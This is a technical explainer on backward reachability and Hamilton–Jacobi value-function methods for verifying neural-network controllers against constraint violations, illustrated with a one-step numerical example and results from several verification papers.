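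Rober, Everett and How leave out disturbances, but one can add them by letting stages 1 and 3 choose w as well as the action. In the one-step example, suppose the actuator can produce any action from −0.5 to 0.5. Then a start can exceed the limit if x0 + 0.5 + 0.6 > 1, so every permitted start is a candidate. Over [0, 1], CROWN recovers u = −0.5·x0, and stage 3 becomes

x0 − 0.5·x0 + 0.6 > 1

which gives x0 > 0.8. Only starts above 0.8 can lead to a violation.

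Over several steps, the boxes cause the same wrapping error as in forward analysis. A state can count as dangerous just because it leads to a spurious corner of the next box. Rober, Everett and How wrote a second algorithm to reduce this error. It goes back over the boxes and keeps a state only if it has a path through all the later boxes to the original target, with an allowed action at every step.

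They compared the two algorithms on a moving object whose state is its position and speed. The controller, a network with two layers of five neurons, sets the object's acceleration. At the earliest time step, the first algorithm's box had an excess area 21.96 times the area of the tightest box around the true set. The second algorithm reduced the excess by 88%, to 2.74 times that area, so its box was still nearly four times as large as the tightest one. It took 3.4 seconds to run, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first.

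### The obstacle that forward analysis could not clear

Rober, Everett and How also trained a small network to steer a ground robot around an obstacle directly ahead. The robot passes above or below the obstacle, depending on which side of the centre line it starts. The forward tool of Everett and colleagues certified that the robot would miss the obstacle when all the starting positions lay above the line, but could not when they lay on both sides. The tool encloses all the robot's possible positions at a given time in one convex shape, and a convex shape that contains the positions above and below the obstacle also contains the obstacle.

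Splitting the starting set is a difficult remedy here because the cut would have to follow the network's decision boundary exactly. Any cell that straddles the boundary has the same problem.

The backward sets contain only the states that could enter the obstacle. Because the controller steers away from the obstacle, these sets stayed close to it over all nine time steps and never overlapped the starting set, so the algorithm certified the loop. The backward analysis took 2.35 seconds, and the inconclusive forward analysis took 0.5 seconds. The researchers then retrained the network with a deliberate fault that sent the robot towards the obstacle from some states. This time the fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the starting set, so the algorithm did not certify the loop.

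Backward sets can also expose a fault that the current starting states never trigger. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) models the robot with nonlinear dynamics, with speed and heading as its actions. The robot started to the left of the obstacle, and the loop passed the safety check. But the backward sets extended to the right of the obstacle, unlike in the linear version.

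The fault arose because the researchers represented the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both ends mean "right". The network had learned to output nearly 0 just above the centre line and nearly 2π just below it. Because its output is continuous, it must pass through π in between, which means "left". A robot to the right of the obstacle would drive straight into it. With angles from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left, where the robot starts.

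### Shrinking the candidate region

The candidate region from stage 1 is often much too large, because it allows for actions that the network would never output. Bounds on the network are loose over a large region, which makes the resulting backward set large too. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats the bounding and solving, using each result as the candidate region for the next round.

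Replacing CROWN with plain interval bounds in the one-step example shows the effect. When the candidate region runs from a to 1, the action is at most −0.5·a. A trajectory starting at x0 can then exceed the limit only if x0 − 0.5·a + 0.6 > 1, which means x0 > 0.4 + 0.5·a.

| Round | Candidate region | Largest action | Starts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | above 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1 | −0.2 | above 0.6 |
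| 3 | 0.6 to 1 | −0.3 | above 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 to 1 | −0.35 | above 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1 | −0.375 | above 0.775 |

Each round halves the distance to the true threshold, 0.8. Refinement does not always get this close, but DRIP guarantees that each set lies inside the previous one and still contains the true set. An engineer can therefore stop after any round and have a valid answer.

DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes, whose faces can point in any direction, and derives the direction of each new face from a face of the target. On the test systems from earlier work, its bounds were up to 371 times tighter and took about 0.3 seconds to compute. However, the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

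Splitting also helps if the cells are well placed. Rober, Katz and colleagues analysed obstacle avoidance for a quadrotor with six state variables. Splitting each variable's range into five parts gave 15,625 cells, and the analysis took 3,796 seconds. Handling the linear programs more efficiently reduced this to 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting, which splits the cells furthest from a sample of states known to reach the target, reduced it to 28 seconds.

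In that test, the first backward set lay entirely inside the target. No state outside the target could enter it in one step, so none could ever enter it. The researchers could stop after one step instead of computing all six.

### States that may and states that must

A disturbance can make one state lead to many possible next states, so "the states that lead to a violation" has two meanings. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* defines both. The *may-set* contains the states from which at least one permitted disturbance leads into the target. The *must-set* contains the states from which every permitted disturbance does.

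In the one-step example, the may-set for a violation is x0 above 0.8, because the most harmful disturbance is 0.6. A state is in the must-set only if even the most helpful disturbance, −0.6, leaves the next state above 1. This requires 0.5·x0 − 0.6 > 1, or x0 > 3.2, so the must-set contains no permitted starting state. The two sets become more similar as the disturbance becomes more predictable. If w could only lie between 0.55 and 0.6, the may-set would be the same, but the must-set would be x0 above 0.9.

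Since tools can usually only approximate these sets, what a result proves depends on the direction of the approximation.

| Computed set | A start inside it | A start outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the may-set | proves nothing | cannot reach the target |
| Under-approximation of the may-set | can reach the target | proves nothing |
| Over-approximation of the must-set | proves nothing | can avoid the target, given a suitable disturbance |
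| Under-approximation of the must-set | always reaches the target | proves nothing |

To prove that a loop respects its constraint, one needs an over-approximation of the may-set that contains none of the permitted starts. An under-approximation could omit a dangerous start and so miss a violation. To prove that a loop reaches a goal, one needs an under-approximation of the must-set that contains all the permitted starts. If the target is a violation instead of a goal, the controller is certain to break the constraint from every start in that under-approximation.

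If a simulated run breaks the limit, its starting state alone is an under-approximation of the may-set. The run proves only that this state is dangerous.

Rober, Everett and How also write of "some" and "all", but they mean some or all of the actions that the bounds on the network allow. Their systems have no disturbance, so the may-set and the must-set are the same.

### FABRIC

FABRIC's method for may-sets extends DRIP to nonlinear physics. It encloses the physics between piecewise-linear bounds and combines these with the network in a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables can encode which side of its bend each relu is on. The method starts with the whole operating region as its candidate, so it needs no limits on the actions. It then refines the region for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round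 shrinks the volume by less than about 1%.

The FABRIC paper compares this with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier backward tool for nonlinear systems, on three systems from ARCH-COMP. The figures below are for five time steps and networks of the size used in the competition.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | FABRIC's method, unrefined | FABRIC's method, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
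| Car model (unicycle) | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

On the cart, the earlier tool was faster, and its set was slightly smaller than the one computed without refinement. On attitude control, refinement gave a set almost 3,000 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's in about half the time. Part of that gap is because HyBReach-MILP often reached the 900-second limit on each optimisation, which made its sets looser.

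Under-approximating the must-set is harder, because every state in the result must reach the target under every disturbance. The most successful of FABRIC's three methods samples states from the over-approximation and keeps those whose forward sets lie inside the target. It fits the largest possible box among them and checks the whole box with a forward analysis. If the check fails, the method repeats the process inside that box.

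An earlier tool, BURNS, found a set about 1.7 times as large on the cart, but without this final check. BURNS found no usable set for the car or attitude control, while all three of FABRIC's methods found one for each. Sampling is slow with more state variables, and the best method needed about an hour and a half for attitude control.

For a run of T steps, FABRIC computes forward sets for the first F steps and backward sets for the remaining B. To prove that no violation occurs, it checks that no forward set contains a forbidden state and that the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward may-set. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the under-approximated must-set.

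| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, constraint | FABRIC, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Car model (unicycle) | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

For checking a constraint, the combination was 4.5 times as fast as forward analysis alone on the car and 1.7 times as fast on attitude control. With a car controller twice the size, it was about seven times as fast. On the cart, the backward steps took more time than they saved. Checking both properties requires only one forward run but two FABRIC runs. Together, the two FABRIC runs take less than half the forward time on the car, but nearly twice the forward time on attitude control.

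Backward steps usually take longer to compute than forward ones, so the researchers limited them to a quarter of the run. They did not look for the best split, and a better one might change these results.

### Exact sets and sets with two sides

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) obtain both forward and backward reachable sets from one calculation. A recurrent network keeps a memory from one time step to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. In their closed loops, one recurrent network is the controller and another models the physical system.

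The method computes the set of all pairs (starting state, state at time t). The forward set contains the time-t states from pairs whose starting state is permitted, and the backward set contains the starting states from pairs whose time-t state is in the target. Neither computation requires inverting the network.

The pairs form a *hybrid zonotope*, which extends an ordinary zonotope with symbols that can only be −1 or 1 and equations that link the symbols. Each two-valued symbol can indicate which of a ReLU's two linear pieces is active, so a hybrid zonotope can represent the set exactly even when the set is non-convex or disconnected. A neuron needs such a symbol only if its input can take both positive and negative values.

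The number of combinations can double with each symbol, so Zhang and Xu let the user set a maximum. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, replacing its bend with the triangle around it adds an area of −l·h/2. The method keeps the bends with the largest triangles exact and replaces the rest, which makes the result an over-approximation.

Their main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. The two networks have 12 memory units in total, and nine binary symbols were enough to represent the exact sets at the fifth step. The researchers chose a small unsafe region, computed every starting point that leads into it at that step, and followed those points forward to get all the unsafe sequences. The result is exact for the network that imitates the carts, but not for the carts themselves.

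Zhang and Xu generally prefer the forward direction for a simple safety check because it needs pairs only for the permitted starting states, whereas the backward direction usually needs them for the whole operating region. When the check fails, they use the backward set to find the starting states responsible.

When exact sets take too much computation, an over-approximation and an under-approximation can be used instead, and the gap between them is the region left undecided. BernBRS, from November 2026, computes both in one run for networks whose neurons use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU. For each cell of the input region, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the quantities that define the target. If the upper bounds put the whole cell inside the target, the algorithm adds the cell to the under-approximation. If any lower bound puts the whole cell outside, it removes the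 cell from both sets. It splits the remaining cells much as branch and bound does, choosing the cut that should most narrow the gap between the bounds.

Albool and Shoukry applied it to a linearised model of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, together with its controller. The guarantee covers that model. They used only experiments to test how the model relates to the original simulator.

### Grading the depth

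With the target "g above 0", a backward set contains every start that can lead to a violation, however shallow. To learn about depth, one can repeat the analysis with deeper targets. In the one-step example, the worst disturbance takes a start x0 to 0.5·x0 + 0.6. The violation can therefore be deeper than d only if

0.5·x0 + 0.6 > 1 + d, which means x0 > 0.8 + 2·d

| Target | May-set | Share of the starting states |
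|---|---|---|
| g above 0 | x0 above 0.8 | 20% |
| g above 0.02 | x0 above 0.84 | 16% |
| g above 0.05 | x0 above 0.9 | 10% |
| g above 0.08 | x0 above 0.96 | 4% |
| g above 0.1 | empty | 0% |

The last row proves that no violation is deeper than 0.1, which agrees with the true worst case. The other rows show which starts can lead to violations of a given depth. With a tolerance of 0.05, starts up to 0.8 are safe, starts between 0.8 and 0.9 can lead only to a mild violation, and starts above 0.9 can lead to one deeper than 0.05. If the engineer can keep the system from starting above 0.9, every remaining violation is mild.

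This reasoning also works with over-approximations. A starting state outside the computed set for "g above 0.05" cannot lead to a violation deeper than 0.05, even if it lies inside the computed set for "g above 0". It may not lead to a violation at all.

Each target needs its own analysis, but later analyses can reuse earlier results. Any starting state that can lead to g above 0.05 can also lead to g above 0, so the set computed for the shallower target can be the first candidate region for the deeper one. A value function avoids the repeated analyses by storing the worst violation depth reachable from each state, usually on a grid.

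For longer runs, the analysis produces one may-set for each time step at which the state could be in the target. The peak violation can exceed d only if the start lies in the union of these sets. The number of may-sets that contain a start also limits how long a violation from it can last. For example, if a start lies in only three may-sets, the violation lasts at most three steps in total. The true maximum may be lower, because the disturbances that cause a violation at one step may prevent it at another.

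### From a backward set to a probability

The shares in the table are also upper bounds on probability. A run with a violation deeper than d must have started in the may-set for d, so

P(Z > d) ≤ P(x0 is in the may-set for d)

In the example, the starting state is uniform on [0, 1], so the probability of any violation is at most 20%, and the probability of a violation deeper than 0.05 is at most 10%. If the starting state were not uniform, each bound would be the probability of starting in the corresponding backward reachable set.

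The bound requires a distribution for the starting state but only a range for the disturbance. This is useful when, for example, an engineer knows how strong the wind can get but not how often it gets that strong. An over-approximated set still gives a valid but weaker bound. In the interval refinement above, the remaining starts after the first round are those above 0.4, which gives a bound of 60%. After the fifth round, the bound is 22.5%.

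Every run that starts in the must-set breaks the limit, so the must-set's share of the starts is a lower bound on the probability of a violation. In the example, the must-set is empty, so the lower bound is 0%. In the variant where w lies between 0.55 and 0.6, the must-set contains 10% of the starts and the may-set contains 20%, so the probability of a violation is between 10% and 20%. If w is uniform over that range, the probability is 15%.

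The upper bound can be far too high when only rare disturbances lead to a violation. The may-set includes a start if any permitted disturbance, however unlikely, leads from it to a violation. In the example, a run from x0 = 0.9 breaks the limit only if w is above 0.55, which happens about 4% of the time. From x0 = 0.81, w has to be above 0.595, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Even from the worst start, x0 = 1, more than nine runs in ten stay within the limit. The bound counts all these starts as if they always led to a violation, so it gives 20% when the exact probability is about 0.8%.

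The may-set in the example is already exact, so it cannot be tightened. Without more information about the disturbance, the upper bound on the probability cannot be reduced below 20%, because if w were always 0.6, every start above 0.8 would break the limit and the probability would be exactly 20%.

Long runs widen the gap. Suppose a violation requires a disturbance from the worst 5% of its range at each of ten steps, and the disturbances are uniform and independent. From a given start, that happens about once in ten trillion runs, but the start still belongs to the may-set. If every permitted start is like this, the bound is 100%.

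## Value functions for depth and duration

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability measures violations of every depth with one function, V. V(x) is the largest value of g that permitted disturbances can force during the rest of a run from state x. If V(x) = 0.05, the worst permitted sequence of disturbances produces a violation 0.05 deep. If V(x) = −0.05, every run from x stays inside the limit by at least 0.05.

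### The equation, with and without a free controller

In the original form of the method, the controller is free to choose any action at every step. It plays a game against the disturbance, in which the controller tries to keep the peak low and the disturbance tries to raise it. The calculation starts at the last step, N, where the peak is simply the current g, and works backward:

V_N(x) = g(x)

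V_k(x) = max( g(x), min over u of max over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) )

In the second line, the worst moment is either now or still to come. *GUARDIAN* (2026) gives the same recursion with the signs reversed because, like most of this literature, it measures the margin of safety instead of the violation. All formulas here are converted to the sign convention of g.

For a system that moves in continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

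max( ∂V/∂t + min over u of max over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w), g(x) − V ) = 0

with V = g at the final time. Here f gives the state's rate of change, and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so ∇V·f is the rate at which the motion carries the state towards worse values. At every state, the larger of the two terms is 0. When g − V is 0, the worst moment is now. Otherwise it lies ahead, and V stays constant along the worst-case run until that moment arrives.

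A learned controller has no choice left to make, because its action at x is always u(x). Only the disturbance optimises, and the minimum over u disappears:

V_k(x) = max( g(x), max over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u(x), w)) )

In the one-step example, V at the last step is x − 1. One step earlier, the controller halves the state and the worst disturbance adds 0.6, so

V(x) = max( x − 1, 0.5x + 0.6 − 1 ) = max( x − 1, 0.5x − 0.4 )

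The second term is larger for every permitted start. At x = 0.9 it gives V = 0.05, which is the deepest violation from that start.

If the actuator can again produce any action from −0.5 to 0.5, a controller free to choose among them would do better from some starting states. The best action is −0.5, which gives V(x) = x − 0.9.

| Start | V with the best controller | V with the learned controller |
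|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An engineer who judged the learned controller by the free-controller function would miss every violation from starts between 0.8 and 0.9. The comparison also shows where retraining the network could help. A better action would have prevented the whole violation from 0.9. Retraining would not help with the violation from 1, because the network already uses the strongest action available.

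States where V is exactly 0 need some care. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that well-known theorems about the sign of V omit necessary conditions. In one counterexample, the obstacle is a single point and the disturbance can push only at full strength, left or right. V is 0 at the start, so the usual theorem implies that the disturbance can force a collision, but the controller can always steer past the point. The problem affects only states exactly on the boundary, and the authors do not think it should worry practitioners.

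### Every tolerance at once

A start x can lead to a violation deeper than d exactly when V(x) > d. In the example this means 0.5x − 0.4 > d, or x > 0.8 + 2d, so one formula gives all the backward sets that previously required five targets. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) states the general rule that level sets of V correspond to level sets of the function that defines the target.

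If the battery maker revises the permitted excess from two degrees to three, the engineer only has to read off a different contour. Negative levels show which starts keep a safety margin. Here, the starts up to 0.6 have V at or below −0.1, so they keep a margin of at least 0.1 under every disturbance.

### What grids cost

The standard solvers store V on a grid. At 100 points per variable, three state variables need a million points and six need a trillion, or about four terabytes at four bytes per point. The competition's quadrotor, with 12 variables, would need 10²⁴ points. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

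Below that limit, grids have an advantage over the sets used in forward analysis. The solver knows the exact state at each grid point, so the network's action there is a single number and no correlation is lost. The solver also doesn't need to wrap a shape around a rotating set. However, a grid value is only an estimate, whereas a box from a forward tool is certain to contain the true set. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, point out that kinks in V cause numerical errors and that the necessary grid resolution is hard to predict.

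### Neural value functions

A neural network, separate from the controller, can represent V without a grid. It takes a state and a time and outputs a value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, reported early versions for two and three state variables that used less memory than grids.

*DeepReach* (2020) made the approach popular for larger systems. It trains the network without the true V, by sampling random states and times and adjusting the weights to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation at those points. DeepReach uses sine activation functions because the equation contains gradients of V, which ReLU networks represent poorly. Training begins at the final time, where V = g, and gradually extends to earlier times.

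*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that, under some technical assumptions, the learned V converges to the true V everywhere if the training loss goes to zero. In practice the loss never reaches zero, so some error remains. Overestimating V causes false alarms, while underestimating it results in missed violations.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a pursuit between two aircraft with six state variables. The problem reduces to three variables, so the researchers could compute the true values on a grid. DeepReach's value was too low at about 53% of states, and it classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe. The researchers then changed the training to aim for slightly high values and to penalise low values more heavily. Their version's value was too low at 0.6% of states, and it classified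 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe. False alarms rose from 0.32% to 0.65% of the safe states, which seems a good trade-off.

They also proved that the remaining error can be corrected. If the residual on the dangerous side is at most δ everywhere, then the learned V is too low by at most δ times the length of the run, and adding that amount to V makes it a valid upper bound. With runs of length 1, their sampled estimates of δ were 0.004 for a system with three state variables, 0.033 for six, 0.054 for nine and 0.158 for thirteen. For scale, the aircraft collide at a distance of 0.25. A finite sample cannot establish a bound that holds everywhere, so these corrections are also estimates, and calibrating a learned value function properly takes further statistical work.

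### Small errors and mild violations

For a mild violation, V lies between 0 and the tolerance, so the states that matter most are close to the zero level. An error in V too small to affect the detection of a deep violation can therefore cause a mild one to be missed.

Suppose a network's estimate of V in the one-step example may be too low by up to 0.05. The true V is between 0 and 0.05 for starts from 0.8 to 0.9, so the network could classify all of them as safe, although they make up half of the starts that can lead to a violation. If the disturbance were ten times as large, V would be 0.5x + 5, and an error of 0.05 would make no difference. The slope of V also matters. Here V rises by only 0.05 when the start moves by 0.1, so an error in V moves the boundary of the safe starts by twice as much, and a flatter V would make the shift larger.

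Formal bounds on the error are still coarse. Solanki and colleagues used a solver that searches symbolically for any state and time where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. When it finds one, they retrain the network near that point and repeat the search. They tested a system with two state variables, position and velocity, and a value network with 16 neurons. They could certify at best that the learned V is within 0.243 of the true V, and that check took about an hour and a half. The minimum of g in that problem is −0.5. In the one-step example, an error of 0.243 would leave only starts below about 0.31 provably safe, although all starts up to 0.8 are safe.

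One can also prove something weaker about V than its accuracy. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, verified for a fixed controller that wherever the learned V is at most 0, the constraint holds and V is still at most 0 at the next step. A run that starts in this region therefore stays safe forever. Their verified regions covered 97% of the truly safe states for a pendulum, 70% for a robot arm with six state variables and 45% for a pole on a cart. The proofs apply to a neural model of the closed loop, without disturbances.

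Such a certificate does not measure the depth of a violation. A positive value could mean a mild violation, a severe one or none at all. To certify a tolerance of 0.05, one would have to replace g with g − 0.05 and train and verify a new network.

### Controllers that misread the state

So far, we have assumed that the learned controller receives its exact state. A camera or position estimate can be wrong, and the controller then chooses its action based on the wrong state. In the one-step example, suppose the reading of x can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, the controller receives 0.8 when the state is 0.9 and brakes too little, so V becomes 0.5x − 0.35. The deepest violation from 0.9 doubles to 0.1.

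*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a method for this case called RoVer-CoRe. It combines the sensor, estimator, controller and physics into one closed loop whose only remaining inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error. The equation for V treats both as adversarial. If the controller is simple, the worst error has an exact formula. If it is a neural network, the method uses a verifier from the CROWN family to bound the network's output over all possible estimates at each grid point, then assumes the worst action within those bounds, which can raise V but not lower it.

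Their first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose error ranges that covered different shares of them. Each value function for a 20-second run took at most two seconds to compute on a grid with 101 points for each of three variables. The aircraft's starting state was safe for ranges covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. It was unsafe at 99.7%, but the method found other settings of the steering formula that made it safe.

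In the second test, a lunar rover steers around obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared an expert controller with a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the controllers' outputs took about 30 minutes, and solving for V took about 20 seconds. The network's unsafe set was consistently larger than the expert's. They attribute this partly to imitation errors and partly to loose bounds, so the comparison does not show how much worse the network is.

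They also ran 10,000 random simulations of the expert controller from every grid point. These missed many of the unsafe states, but the estimates settled within the first tenth of the runs, so an engineer could not have told from the estimates that any states were missing.

On a simplified rover problem, NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, produced an unsafe set 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a run of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because NNV's errors accumulate from step to step. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took under half a minute on a graphics processor. The problem has three state variables, so it suits a grid.

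The version with a free controller is harder, because a controller cannot choose the best action for a state it does not know. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) handles this by making the estimate and its uncertainty part of the state. Describing the uncertainty in three variables adds six numbers to the state, so the paper uses a neural value function. It guarantees a probability of being safe at each moment, which is weaker than guaranteeing the same probability of being safe throughout the run.

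### A budget for time outside

V measures how far a run exceeds the limit but not for how long. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin's framework for soft constraints therefore adds a clock, z, to the state. The clock starts at the budget Q, the total time the system may spend outside the soft constraint. It counts down in real time while the system is outside and stops while it is inside. The task is to reach a target, such as a runway, without breaking the hard constraints, and to arrive inside the soft constraint with z at or above 0.

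Their value function, W, is at most 0 exactly when the controller can guarantee all of this against every disturbance. The budget is an input to W, so one calculation covers every budget, much as V covers every depth. For each starting state, the smallest Q at which W is at most 0 is the shortest time outside that the controller can guarantee.

The difficulty is that the clock's rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the soft constraint. This makes W discontinuous, and the usual theory and solvers need a continuous function. Mballo and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp. If c is the distance outside the soft constraint, the clock runs at the rate

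min(1, max(0, c/ε))

so it reaches full speed only at a distance ε. This gives a continuous function W_ε, which approaches W as ε shrinks.

The ramp undercounts the time spent just outside the limit, where the mildest violations occur. Mballo and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the time that disturbances could hold a run in that narrow band, and that allowing for this time keeps the answer safe. Computing this time at every grid point would take too long, so for the first example below they used ε = 0.001 and a fixed margin of 0.001, after checking that the sets had stopped changing as ε shrank. The results for budgets above zero are therefore probably very accurate, but they are not strict guarantees.

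| | Simple vertical lander | DC9-30 airliner without engine power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting height | up to 18 m | up to 40 m |
| Time allowed | 1 s | 10 s |
| Hard speed limits | −15 to 15 m/s | 61 to 83 m/s |
| Soft speed limits | −10 to 10 m/s | 66 to 78 m/s |
| Fastest touchdown (vertical speed) | 1 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| Budgets | 0, 0.06, 0.3 and 0.6 s | 0, 5 and 10 s |

Both vehicles also face wind. In both examples, the set of starting states from which a safe landing is guaranteed grows with the budget, and with a budget of 0 the framework gives the same answer as the classical method. The lander has one second to descend, so from above 10 metres it has to exceed its soft limit of 10 metres per second and draw on the budget. Simulated runs from the edges of the sets used their entire budgets under the worst disturbances.

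The airliner can land safely from above roughly 22 metres only by breaking the soft speed limits. Treating those limits as hard would rule out any safe landing from there, and a pilot without engines cannot go around for another attempt. The budget of 10 seconds equals the length of the whole run, so the soft limits apply only at touchdown.

The budget caps the duration of a violation, and the hard limits cap its depth. The lander may exceed its soft limit by up to 5 metres per second for as long as the budget lasts. The clock adds a dimension to the grid, which increased the lander's grid from 90,000 points to 18 million.

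Both examples assume a controller that always takes the best action according to W_ε. A learned controller may do worse, so its set of safe starting states lies inside the computed one and could be much smaller. To check a given controller, one would replace the choice of action in the equation with the controller's output, as with V, and optimise only over the disturbance. The ramp still works because the output of a relu network is continuous.

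If the only question is how long a fixed controller can stay outside, no clock is needed. The worst number of steps outside, D, follows from a recursion like the one for V:

D_k(x) = (1 if g(x) > 0, otherwise 0) + max over w of D_{k+1}(f(x, u(x), w))

In the one-step example, D is 1 for starts above 0.8 and 0 for the rest. Over longer runs, the disturbances that cause the deepest violation may differ from those that cause the longest one. V and D then describe different runs, and there may be no single run that reaches both values.

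### The dispute over worst-case disturbances

Critics object that an analysis exaggerates the risk if it assumes the most harmful disturbance at every moment, because real disturbances such as wind do not behave that way. In the game with a free controller, the disturbance can even respond to the controller's current action. Paudel and Borquez acknowledge that this advantage makes the resulting notion of safety conservative.

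For a fixed controller, that advantage disappears because the state already determines the action. V is then the peak under the worst permitted disturbance sequence, which may still be very unlikely. From x = 0.9 in the one-step example, V is 0.05, but runs end 0.55 below the limit on average, and fewer than one in a hundred exceed it by more than 0.04.

The reply is that worst-case analysis needs no probability model, and often no good one exists. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the same adversarial disturbance to represent gusts, hostile agents and unmodeled friction. Friction is the most persuasive example. If the model underestimates it, the error pushes the same way at every step, so a long series of harmful pushes is not improbable. Givens and colleagues tested this kind of error by making the pursuing aircraft faster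 and the other slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the speed error roughly matched the safety margin used in training, and then rose.

The reply is weaker than it sounds because someone still has to choose the range of the disturbance. Lin and colleagues note that they can always make the range wide enough to contain every error, but that doing so makes the result more conservative. In practice, they chose the range from the frequency of observed errors, and the verdict for the taxiing aircraft changed between 99.68% and 99.7% coverage. Neither figure is the probability of a safe run, since a single error outside the range could invalidate the guarantee.

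The dispute matters less if V never exceeds the tolerance, because every violation is then mild however likely the disturbances are. If V exceeds the tolerance for some starting states, whether that is acceptable depends on how often such violations happen, which V does not measure.

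## Violation probability from a disturbance model

A worst-case analysis needs only the range of the disturbance. If an engineer also knows how often each disturbance occurs, a similar backward calculation gives the probability of a violation. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, describe how randomness changes the question from whether the state can enter a set to how likely it is to do so, because some runs are then more likely than others.

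The running example is a building where at most one room's heater can be on at a time. Random Gaussian (bell-curve) fluctuations disturb each room's temperature. A Gaussian has no largest value, so there is always some chance that a fluctuation will push the temperature past any given limit. Every starting state therefore belongs to the may-set for a violation, whatever the controller does, and controllers can be compared only by how probable a violation is under each.

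### The recursion

Let p_k(x) be the probability that a run in state x at step k violates the constraint at that step or later. The calculation starts at the last step, N, and works backward:

p_N(x) = 1 if g(x) > 0, otherwise 0

p_k(x) = 1 if g(x) > 0, otherwise E[ p_{k+1}(f(x, u(x), w)) ]

E is the average over disturbances, weighted by their probabilities. Outside the safe set, the violation has already happened, so the probability is 1. Inside it, the probability is the average of the violation probabilities at the next step. If the starting state is also random, the overall probability is the average of p_0 over the starting states.

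Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive this recursion for a fixed controller in terms of the probability of staying safe, 1 − p. The method goes back to Abate, Prandini and colleagues, who chose the controller's actions to minimize the probability of a violation. Summers and Lygeros extended it in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) to runs that must also reach a target.

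The recursion assumes each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. Wind often breaks this assumption because a strong gust usually lasts more than one time step. The usual remedy is to include the gust's strength in the state, which adds a dimension.

Replacing "g(x) > 0" with "g(x) > y" in both lines gives the probability of a violation deeper than y. The value function V covered every depth at once, but here each depth needs its own recursion, because the probability of exceeding one depth does not determine the probability of exceeding another.

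### The exact answer for the one-step example

From a start x0, the example ends more than y above the limit if w is above 1 + y − 0.5·x0. Since w is uniform over a range 1.2 wide, the probability of this is

(0.5·x0 − 0.4 − y) / 1.2

whenever that is positive. It is 0 at x0 = 0.8 + 2y and rises in a straight line to (0.1 − y)/1.2 at x0 = 1. The starts are uniform on [0, 1], so the average over them is the area of a triangle with base 2·(0.1 − y) and height (0.1 − y)/1.2:

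P(Z > y) = (0.1 − y)² / 1.2, for y from 0 to 0.1

The backward sets gave upper bounds on the same probabilities.

| Depth y | Bound from the backward set | Exact probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.83% | 24 |
| 0.02 | 16% | 0.53% | 30 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.21% | 48 |
| 0.08 | 4% | 0.033% | 120 |

The bounds become worse as the depth increases, because a deeper violation needs a stronger push. The exact figures also show that a quarter of all violations are deeper than 0.05, so three quarters are mild if that is the tolerance.

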